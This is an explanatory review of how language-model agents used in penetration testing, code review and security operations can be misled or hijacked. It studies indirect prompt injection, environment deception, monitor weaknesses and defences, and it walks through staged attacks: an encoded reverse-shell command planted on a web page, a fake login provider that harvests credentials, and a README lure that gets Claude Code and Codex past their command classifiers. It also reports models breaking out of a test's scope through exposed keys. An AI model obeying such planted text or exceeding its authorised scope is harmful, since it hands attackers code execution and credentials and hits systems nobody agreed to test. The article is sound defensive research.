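# Adversarial robustness of language-model agents in offensive and defensive cybersecurity

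## What security agents do and how an opponent can reach them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to work on a task over many steps with software tools. Security teams use such agents to attack networks with the owner's permission, search program code for flaws and sort the alerts that monitoring systems raise. Criminals can use them too. In all these uses, the agent reads text that an opponent may have written, such as a page on the machine under attack, a comment in a source file or a line in a log. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the agent keeps to the task its user authorised, and keeps reaching correct conclusions, when an opponent has written that text to mislead it.

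### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes one prompt and returns one answer. An agent instead repeats a cycle, described in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026). The agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before picking the next one. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model. The harness also supplies the agent's memory, permissions and standing instructions.

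In a small penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find a system's weaknesses, a company might ask an agent to check one web server at one address and leave everything else alone. These limits are the test's scope. The agent first has its harness run a port scanner, a tool that tries a machine's numbered network ports and lists the ones that respond. The results come back as text. One port has a web service whose banner, the line that identifies a service, gives a program name and version number. The agent looks up the version, reads about a known flaw in the login page, and plans a request to test for it. The reply contains an unexpected error message, so the agent changes the request and tries again. After dozens of rounds, it writes a report.

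Nearly everything the agent learned about the server in that test came from the server itself. The banner, the login page and the error message are all tool output, meaning text that a tool returns to the agent, and whoever controls the server can put anything in them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs by how far the agent can trust them. It classes the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted, and tool output as untrusted. But the model processes all of these inputs as one sequence of text, with markers between the parts.

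Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so a bad input can affect later tasks. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports on a review of 111 studies, one of which found that a web page could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The instructions carried over into later sessions and onto other sites.

### Three jobs

Progress is easiest to see in penetration testing, because a break-in either works or fails. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, in every completed run. The institute had not planted any way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the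 fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It also lists three caveats: the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The last caveat matters most for robustness, because the runs tested the agent's skill at attacking but not how it would fare against people who fight back.

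Agents performed less well in the studies covered by the review that Markovic describes. They did well at single stages of an attack but lost track of passwords, sessions and routes when they moved to the next stage. On one benchmark, agents succeeded in 31% of complete attacks. The research system Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best comparison system did so in 3. The experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and many probably used weaker models than the ones the institute tested, so the 31% is likely too low for the best agents of late 2026. One recurring mistake bears directly on robustness. Agents took plausible-looking output as proof that an action had worked, even when no opponent was trying to mislead them.

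In vulnerability discovery, the agent reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might be, and often runs the program to check. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, tested models on finding previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The newer model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests the difficulty labels are rough. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) credits AI with speeding up both the finding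 and the fixing of vulnerabilities.

Defence happens largely in the security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's logs and respond to intrusions. An agent there pulls the log lines around an alert, judges whether it is an intrusion or a false alarm (triage), and proposes or carries out a repair (remediation). Vendors differ in how much they let the agent do. AlertZero, a preview product that Daws (2026) describes in *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*, investigates alerts and proposes responses with supporting evidence. Blackpoint Cyber designed its agent to contain high-confidence threats to user accounts by itself, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Both sources are launch announcements, which show what the companies sell but not how well it works.

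Defensive work is harder to score clearly than offensive work. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an explanation from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that defensive work often has no clear success state, whereas an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's mistakes also affect the live systems they are trying to protect.

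### Injection, deception and hijack

Prompt injection began as something users did to the chatbots they were using. For example, a printer company might instruct its chatbot to discuss only printers, and a visitor might ask it to ignore those instructions and write a limerick. If the chatbot writes the limerick, the visitor has carried out a direct prompt injection.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that someone other than the user has written into material the system reads, and that the system follows as if they came from the user. In a harmless case, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction for any AI reader to answer in French, and the system writes the summary in French.

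Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own GPT-4 applications. Text on a web page worked even when human visitors could not see it. They noted that an attacker could also put the text in code that other programmers import, email it to a system that processes mail, or trick a user into pasting it. A short first injection could make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, later named the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse", in which a system misreads data as commands.

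An opponent can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions, by placing false facts, decoys or misleading evidence in the text it reads. This is called environment deception. For example, if a server's banner gives the wrong version number, an agent may waste time looking for flaws that the server does not have. A filter that searches for instructions will miss the false banner because it contains none. Defenders have long used the same trick against human attackers with honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract, watch or delay intruders.

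A hijack is an outcome in which the opponent gets the agent to take an action of the opponent's choosing. For example, a page that the agent was asked only to summarize might also get it to create an empty file with a name the page's author picked. This is a hijack, though a harmless one. Injection is the obvious way to hijack an agent, but deception can also work. A false note that a second address belongs to the same client may lead a penetration-testing agent to scan a machine that the opponent selected. In other cases, deception changes only the agent's conclusions and not its actions, so that it calls a vulnerable server safe.

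### Three opponents

A threat model describes who the opponent is, what they control and what they want. In *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, Dev and Nath (2026) consider the most realistic opponent of a penetration-testing agent to be one who can shape what the agent reads while it runs but cannot alter the model, because the agent reads data from the target, which is an untrusted source. Their taxonomy also covers opponents who poison training data or tamper with tools. Opponents of agents that review code or watch logs are limited in the same way, since they can shape the code or log entries the agent reads but cannot alter the model.

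When an agent attacks a machine, its opponent is whoever controls that machine. If the agent works for a criminal, the opponent is the machine's owner, who has good reason to set traps. In an authorised test, the owner is the client and normally wants the test to succeed, but other people may control part of the target, such as an earlier intruder who still has access or a stranger who can post comments on the site. The opponent can write the banners, pages, files and error messages that the agent reads, and an owner can also add decoy machines.

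The most valuable thing an opponent can gain is remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on the tester's machine. An agent that can issue shell commands may give them this ability, particularly if nobody checks the commands first. Dev and Nath describe HackSynth, a research system that runs fully autonomously, and PentestGPT, which has a person validate each action. The opponent may also want the agent's credentials, including passwords it collected earlier in the test. Easier aims are to hide the one real vulnerability or to keep the agent busy with decoys until its budget runs out.

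An agent that reviews code reads the work of authors it cannot vet. An opponent might contribute to an open-source project or publish a library that companies import. They control the code, comments, function names, documentation and test files. Usually they want a flaw or malicious code to get through review unnoticed. If the agent also builds and runs the code to check its guesses, the opponent may be able to run commands on the agent's machine and steal secrets from it, such as the keys a company uses to publish its software.

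An intruder whose actions end up in a log has the least room to write text for the agent to read. Logs record some text that outsiders choose, such as the username typed into a login form, the name of an uploaded file, or the string that identifies a browser. These fragments tend to be short and sit among thousands of legitimate entries that the intruder cannot normally change. The intruder mainly wants the agent to file a real intrusion as a false alarm, but may also set off a flood of meaningless alerts to waste the defenders' time. If the agent can disable accounts or change firewall rules, the intruder can also try to make it cut off legitimate users. Chismon's remark about mistakes on live systems applies even more when someone is trying to cause them.

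Researchers have studied some of these opponents more than others. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks up to October 2025. The goal was to corrupt the system's actions or conclusions in 30 papers, to steal data in four, and to make the system unusable in two. Only two of the 37 covered attacks on hacking agents, so much of what researchers know about injection comes from other kinds of system.

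### Robustness and how experimenters measure it

Robustness in this sense covers both conduct, which means resisting planted instructions, and judgement, which means recognising false information. An agent that ignores every planted instruction can still fail on judgement if it believes a forged banner. A robust agent must also do its job. One that refused to read any tool output could not be hijacked through it but would be useless, so careful experimenters also report how many legitimate tasks an agent completes.

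Agents can also fail when no opponent is present. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, a model from each of four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) got into systems outside the security test it was undergoing, usually through simple means such as an exposed password or key. Those are serious failures to stay in scope, but adversarial robustness concerns cases where an opponent is trying to make the agent fail.

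This kind of robustness also differs from refusing misuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which users work against the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user's intent. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests cover users who ask for forbidden help, so a model could refuse every request in them and still obey an instruction in a server's error message while doing legitimate work for an honest user.

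The usual measure of an attack on an agent is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its stated goal. If 10 of 40 runs end in a hijack, the rate is 25%. The meaning of the rate depends on that goal. One test that Nasr and colleagues reused counts a success when the model prints a fixed phrase, a much weaker result than running code on someone's machine. They also warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

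A low success rate can also mislead when the opponent can try repeatedly. If independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% rate, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a defence that stops a text once may stop it every time, though opponents rarely keep sending the same text.

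In a fixed attack test, the experimenter runs a defence against attacks written before the defence was known. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and revises the attack until it works. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a common way to automate this, in which a second language model writes an attack, reads the victim's reply and rewrites the attack, all without access to the victim's internals.

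Attacks can succeed far more often when they are adapted to a defence than when they are fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences make the user's intended task more explicit to the model. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks exceeded 95% against both. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, so the results show that these defences can be broken, but not how little computing it would take. Even so, a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks alone is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

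How far an opponent can adapt depends on what they can see. The owner of an attacked server sees the agent's requests arrive and can change the next page in response. A code author can often run the same public tool on their code repeatedly before submitting it. An intruder may learn only whether the stolen account still works the next day.

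## Theoretical arguments: why the weakness exists and why security work makes it worse

An agent reads its user's instructions and its opponent's text as a single sequence. Several researchers trace prompt injection to this design, and some conclude that current kinds of models can't be guaranteed to resist it. They are right, but that leaves open how often a well-trained model will fail.

### The attention argument

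Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, locate the problem in attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different parts of its input:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, or list of numbers. From each vector it computes a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. To update a token, the model multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it has access to, giving each a score. Dividing the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, stops them from growing with that length. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, if there are two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The output is the weighted average of the values.

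The formula has no term for where a token came from, so the higher-scoring token gets the larger weight even if an attacker wrote the page it is on. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning conclude that attention "makes no distinction between trusted and untrusted content".

That is true of the formula but not necessarily of a trained model. The formula has no term for grammar either, and models learn grammar well. Queries and keys depend on learned parameters and on the surrounding text, which includes the markers between the user's request and tool output. Training could therefore lead a model to give low scores to commands that follow a tool-output marker, though the formula doesn't require it to.

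Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, state the argument as a theorem. They argue that no method working only inside the shared sequence can guarantee that a model's decisions about refusals, tool calls and memory depend on what untrusted text means, rather than on how an attacker words or encodes it.

Part of the proof concerns classifiers that separate trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal vectors. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of vector have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. At TV = 0.98, even the best classifier errs 1% of the time. The two kinds must overlap at the input layer, because a word such as "write" has the same vector in a user's request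 and on an attacker's page. In deeper layers, context changes the vectors, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the two kinds still overlap.

The rest of the proof concerns training, which covers only finitely many of the unlimited ways an attacker can rephrase, translate or encode a message. Correct decisions on the training examples therefore do not guarantee correct decisions on the others. The proof then concludes that the model does fail on some input, which does not follow from the lack of a guarantee. The same reasoning would apply to almost any skill that a model learns from examples. The proof also gives no failure rate, so the theorem is compatible with a model that obeys one injection in a billion and with one that obeys half of them.

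### What models learn about the source of text

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models learn the distinction in practice. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal vectors of four open models, using identical web text wrapped in different role markers so that the probes could pick up only the effect of the markers. The probes also worked on ordinary conversations, which suggests that the models represent roles internally.

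However, the markers had only a weak effect on the models. When Ye and colleagues put text in a user's style inside tool-output markers, the probes still gave it an average probability of 76–88% of being user text, depending on the model. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the planted command the same and varying only the framing around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes rated the command least user-like and 70% of the time where they rated it most user-like.

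Another of their attacks planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against all but one of the models in that test, and the imitation raised the rate to 56–70%. In a related chat experiment, rewriting the fake reasoning in a different style while keeping the same argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues infer that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking who wrote what. That would help explain why attacks adapted to a defence work so much better than fixed ones. The models they probed are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the finding may not fully apply to those.

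### Separation built into the model

Some researchers have added the missing mark of trust to the model itself. The harness can tell the model which text came from a tool through a channel outside the text, where an attacker cannot forge it. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) used this information to rotate the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and replaced every pair (x, y) with (−y, x), so the same word enters the model as a different vector when it comes from a tool. They trained the models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. Average attack success was 4.9% on one benchmark and 36% on another, compared with 14.7% and 45% for models that had only text markers.

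Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the designs their theorem does not cover, yet more than a third of the attacks on it still succeeded on the harder benchmark. An unforgeable mark shows where a token came from, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, change the attention formula directly:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k + log σ(g))V

A model runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In each head, g is a learned number that depends on whether the tokens involved are trusted, and σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. Adding log σ(g) inside the softmax multiplies a token's weight by σ(g) before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose two tokens would otherwise get a weight of 0.5 each. If σ(g) is 1 for the user's token and 0.1 for the web page's, the weights become about 0.91 and 0.09. Other heads can still attend to the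 page normally, so the model can summarise it.

Shilov and colleagues tested these gates on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using attacks from a second model trained to write them. The strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time against the unmodified model, 85% against a version fine-tuned to ignore injections, and 10% against the version with gates. An attacker with full access to the model's internals could still succeed in half of the test cases, but needed about three times as much computing. These results are evidence against the view that the architecture makes separation hopeless.

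Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop environment deception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the arguments an agent passes to its tools even when the agent follows no planted instruction.

### Comparisons with older flaws

Computer systems treated data as instructions long before language models existed. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's input into a command written in SQL, the language its database uses. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change what the command does. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

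In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's NCSC, David C warns that comparing the two attacks misleads developers into expecting a similar fix. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and advises developers to make it less likely and limit the damage.

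ASIDE and the attention gates weaken this contrast a little, since both carry the source of each token outside the text, much as a parameterised query does. But a database never executes a value passed this way, whereas a gated model sometimes follows instructions in one. The history of SQL injection is a closer parallel. David C recalls that it peaked around 2010, after many websites came to depend on databases, and that better practices took a decade of breaches to arrive. Companies are similarly building language models into their products before better practices are in place.

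Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning prefer a comparison with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script on a website and the browsers of later visitors run it. This fits the route of an indirect injection well, since a third party plants text that harms whoever reads it. But the defense against cross-site scripting does not work here. A website can convert the few characters that mark code on a web page into harmless ones, but no such characters mark an instruction in English. For a similar reason, David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly.

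Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved room for and the processor runs some of the excess as code. In 2003 the chip maker AMD introduced a way to mark parts of memory as data that the processor must not run. Attackers got around it by stringing together pieces of code already in the program. An agent that never obeys instructions on a web page has a similar weakness, because false facts on the page can still lead it to misuse its legitimate tools.

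David C compares language models to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. David C considers the models "inherently confusable" and therefore thinks developers should worry less about the text that reaches an agent and more about what the agent can do. The comparison fits hijacks, but it is less useful when the opponent only wants the agent to reach a wrong conclusion, such as that a vulnerable server is secure.

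### Why security agents are a hard case

A penetration-testing agent seeks out hostile text that an email assistant encounters only occasionally. Dev and Nath argue that the usual safeguards for chatbots assume a human supervisor, single exchanges, trusted input, and text-only output. A penetration-testing agent can break all four assumptions, since it may run for many steps unsupervised, read what the target sends, and turn its own output into shell commands.

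Such an agent also cannot refuse to act on what it reads, because that text may contain information it needs. An error message may name the parameter that a request lacks, and a project's documentation may explain how to build the code under review. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks specify the whole task in the user's prompt, which makes defences that ignore or suppress everything else look better than they are. Many defences that looked effective on such benchmarks were not effective on tasks where the agent had to decide what to do from what it read.

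The attention gates have related drawbacks. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some legitimate tasks, such as installing a software package, require an agent to follow outside instructions. On one of four agent benchmarks, the gates cut the share of tasks that a Llama model completed from 33.7% to 18.3%, though they had little effect on the other three. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11% of injections without the gates and 3% with them, which is a problem for a security agent because its user would want to know about the attempts.

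Security work also makes a hijack harder to spot, because the malicious action resembles the agent's normal work. In one attack that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning staged, an agent mistook an encoded command on the target's page for evidence of a vulnerability, decoded it and prepared to run it. Human testers also decode strings and run exploits, so neither step would stand out.

A monitor that looks for suspicious actions is much less useful when an agent's legitimate work includes the same actions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an opponent hijacks one run in 1,000, that every hijacked run opens a remote command session, and that the monitor raises an alarm whenever a run does so. If an email assistant opens such a session in only one of every 10,000 legitimate runs, about 91% of the alarms are hijacks. If a penetration-testing agent does so in half of its legitimate runs, only about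 0.2% are hijacks, too few for the alarm to be useful.

The monitor could instead check the session's destination, which would help if a hijacked agent contacted an out-of-scope machine. In the staged attack, however, the command would have connected the agent's machine to the server under test, which was in scope, so a list of permitted addresses would have allowed it.

A successful hijack can also do more damage in security work than in most other uses. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A penetration-testing agent's tools include a shell and working exploits, and the agent may also hold passwords from the client's network and keys to paid online services. Dev and Nath warn that a manipulated agent could attack unintended targets, such as a company that never agreed to be tested.

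David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that sorts email from strangers can follow this rule by having no access to sensitive tools. A penetration-testing agent has more trouble following it because it must use its exploits right after reading the target's pages.

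### How exposure accumulates

Even a low success rate per attempt can make a hijack likely over a long test. If each hostile tool output has a *p* = 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent, and the attempts are independent, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives about a 92% chance of at least one hijack over *n* = 500 outputs. The chance passes 50% after roughly 140 outputs. To keep it below 5% over 500 outputs, *p* would have to be about 0.01%.

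A value of 0.5% is realistic for a recent model. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a single attempt on an external injection benchmark succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.2% against Opus 5, and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic calls a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on that benchmark.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true. This can be checked against published results for repeated attempts, including older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table compares the measured share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded with the share the formula predicts. The last two rows are for Opus 5 with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

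| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, injection benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, injection benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
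| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and the gap tends to grow with the number of attempts. Some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so successes cluster. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario.

Clustering can greatly lower the 92% figure. Suppose that one opponent in ten has found an approach that works 5% of the time, and the other nine have found nothing. The average *p* is still 0.5%, but an agent that reads 500 outputs from a single opponent faces a 10% chance of a hijack, because the capable opponent almost certainly succeeds and the others never do. More generally, if *p* varies between situations but stays fixed within each one, the formula with the average *p* gives an upper limit on the chance of a hijack. The reduction is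 smaller for a firm that runs many tests. Over 20 tests against different opponents, the chance of at least one hijack is back up to 88%.

The upper limit no longer holds if *p* rises during a test, as it can against an adaptive attacker. Anthropic's attackers had refined their methods on the same scenarios using earlier models, and Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they face and risk detection with each attempt. But none of the tests in the table involved penetration testing, where hostile commands are harder to distinguish from the agent's legitimate work. Even for one model, *p* depends heavily on the setting. In a browser test with attacks by professional testers, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards.

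The number of hostile outputs also depends on the job. Five hundred is plausible in one long test of a server the opponent controls, but an intruder who can reach an agent only through log entries gets far fewer chances.

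## Demonstrated hijackings of released tools

Anthropic's published injection rates are a weak guide to how security agents behave, because none of them come from penetration tests. Some researchers have attacked security agents directly, by building a hostile website, login page or code library and using it to make an agent act for the attacker.

### A web server that hijacks its tester

CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, is an open framework for agents that scan systems, exploit flaws and write reports. It has thousands of users. Rynning discovered that a website could hijack it and reported the problem, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then developed the discovery into a set of attacks. The basic attack has four stages:

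1. The agent asks the server for its headers, the technical lines that come before a web page. The server returns ordinary ones, and the agent decides to look more closely.
2. The agent fetches the page. On it, the researchers had put a note worded like a system message. It announces a vulnerability and directs any agent with orders to exploit the site to run an encoded command.
3. The agent tells its user that it has found a vulnerability and decodes the command. If run, the command would connect the tester's machine to the server and let the server's owner run programs on it.
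4. The agent prepares to run the command.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning stopped the run there, so they inferred the final takeover rather than observing it. The inference is safe because the command is a standard way to open such a connection. They put the whole sequence at under 20 seconds. In another attack, they let the theft happen, and the agent sent the server its machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. The variables the server received included an access key.

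CAI already had a safeguard against this, which wrapped every server response in a label with an instruction to treat the contents as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning concluded that the safeguard helped the attack because the model treated the label as a sign that the contents were trustworthy. But they report no runs without the label, and they would need such runs to support this conclusion. Ye and colleagues found that such markers have only a weak effect on models, so the label may have had no effect. Some variants of the attack also included a forged copy of the marker that ends a tool's output, so that the text after it appeared to come from somewhere else.

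They tested 14 variants ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, or 91.4%.

| How the attack delivered its command | Variants | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| As a direct instruction | 2 | 20 of 20 |
| In an encoded form | 4 | 39 of 40 |
| Assembled from shell variables | 2 | 19 of 20 |
| In a script that the agent writes and then runs | 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Disguised with look-alike characters | 2 | 17 of 20 |
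| Through Python instead of the shell | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| Inside comments or documentation | 1 | 7 of 10 |

The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, which is the share of variants that worked at least once. The differences between categories are less reliable than the overall result, since 7 successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning don't name the language model behind CAI, so it's hard to know how much of the weakness a newer model would remove.

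### The defence that stopped every attempt

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of defence:

- **A sandbox.** The agent's commands run inside a container, which is meant to keep a hijacked agent away from the rest of the tester's machine.
- **A check on web pages.** The tool that fetches pages searches them for signs of injection and returns an error if it finds any. It also labels all outside content as data.
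- **A check on new files.** The agent can't save scripts that decode a hidden command and run it.
- **Checks on inputs and outputs.** Fixed patterns and an AI model look for injections in what the agent reads, and a further rule blocks web requests that contain shell commands.

With these layers in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the delay averaged about 12 milliseconds. The paper has no separate results for each layer, so it is unclear which layers stopped the attacks. One part of the defence is a new version of the label that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning thought had backfired.

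The result is weak evidence about new attacks, because the researchers fitted some of the rules to attacks they already had. One rule in the web-page check looks for a particular phrase from their own attack texts, next to the characters that make a shell run a command. An attacker could avoid matching that rule by using a different phrase.

The number of attempts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 140 attempts, this is about 2%. But the 140 attempts include only 14 different attacks, and for *n* = 14 the limit is about 19%. Even that figure assumes that the 14 were a random sample of what attackers will try and that nobody used them to design the defence.

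Every variant had got past CAI's earlier guardrails, which is a reason for caution about the new ones. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed other defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge that their protection is fragile and expect new model capabilities to open ways around it. The AI-based check might generalise better than the fixed patterns, but they didn't test it against an attacker who knew it was there.

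### A fake login provider

The attacks on CAI all depended on planted instructions. In *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters*, a talk at the security conference TROOPERS, Vervier (2026) described a way to steal passwords from a penetration-testing agent without planting instructions.

The attack exploits single sign-on, the arrangement behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". The application sends a visitor to a separate login provider, often on another company's domain. The provider checks the visitor's password and sends them back with proof of who they are. To test the parts of an application behind the login, an agent has to follow this redirect and enter credentials on a site other than the one it is testing.

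In Vervier's scenario, a company keeps its code in a public repository and has an agent continuously test its application before each release. An attacker posts a bug report there about a problem with the application's login provider and includes an address that the attacker controls. The agent reads the report while gathering information, decides to test the address, and tries to log in there with the credentials it has. The fake provider at that address records the usernames, passwords, one-time codes and access tokens the agent submits. It can also return a plausible error, such as a notice that the password has expired, to get the agent to try again.

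The attacker never contacts the agent. *Counteroffensive AI*, the TROOPERS conference summary of the talk, lists support tickets and user profiles as other places to leave such a hint.

Vervier stresses that the attack involves no prompt manipulation. The attack is environment deception that ends in a hijack, because the agent sends credentials to a destination the attacker chose. Neither filtering for instructions nor perfectly separating them from data would stop it.

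Vervier considers four countermeasures and rejects each of them:

- **A list of approved login providers.** Some companies run their own providers, which a general list would leave out, so the agent couldn't test their applications.
- **A check on where the redirect came from.** The agent could trust only providers that the application itself sends it to. Vervier argues that this fails for undocumented services.
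- **Better instructions to the agent.** No wording in a prompt can establish who owns a domain.
- **Human confirmation.** A person could approve each new provider, but then the agent would no longer work on its own.

Vervier's conclusion that the vulnerability is inseparable from the feature is too strong. A client usually knows which login providers it uses and could list them in the scope of the test. An agent that found another provider could report it without sending it a real password. This would make the agent worse at examining forgotten login services, which clients may well want it to find, but the client can choose whether to accept that limitation.

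Vervier's more modest advice to companies in the talk is to use accounts that exist only for the test, issue new credentials after every test, and search user-written content for planted references. The first two measures wouldn't prevent the theft, but they would make the stolen passwords less useful.

The slides include other goals for an attacker, such as making the agent attack a third party's systems or its own control interface. They also suggest a way to recognise an agent: a website owner encodes an address so that a language model can read it immediately but a person has to decode it, then measures how quickly a visitor requests that address.

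Vervier published no success rate for the fake provider, so it is unclear whether agents fall for it nearly every time or only occasionally. In the talk, Vervier promised to publicly release the fake provider and a practice application. Other researchers could use them to measure the rate.

### A security review that runs the attacker's program

Anthropic and OpenAI promote their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, for finding vulnerabilities in software. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published Friendly Fire, an attack that exploits this use. A user asks the agent to review a third-party library for security problems, and the agent runs a program that the attacker hid in the library.

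Milanov and Khlaaf attacked Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex running on GPT-5.5. They used standard installations with one setting changed. Claude Code ran in auto mode, in which a classifier allows commands it judges safe and either blocks the others or asks the user about them. Codex ran in auto-review, in which a second agent decides on requests that would normally go to the user.

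They started with a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added two layers of deception. One layer makes the hidden program look harmless. A script refers to several well-known code-checking tools but also launches the program. They put the source code of a genuine security checker with a matching name next to the program, so that the program would look like the compiled version. They had noticed that Claude Code often inspects a compiled program before running it, so they copied some of the source code's text into the program for Claude Code to find.

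The other layer gives the agent a reason to run the script. Milanov and Khlaaf added a short passage to the project's introductory README file that recommended the script as a routine security check for contributors. They avoided an open command to the agent because they expected the models' safeguards to catch one. The maintainer of another library, jqwik, had already planted a cruder injection, which Claude Code stopped.

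They then asked the agent to run security tests on the folder. The agent explored the files, found the recommendation, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them without asking the user. Sometimes it skipped the script and ran the program directly.

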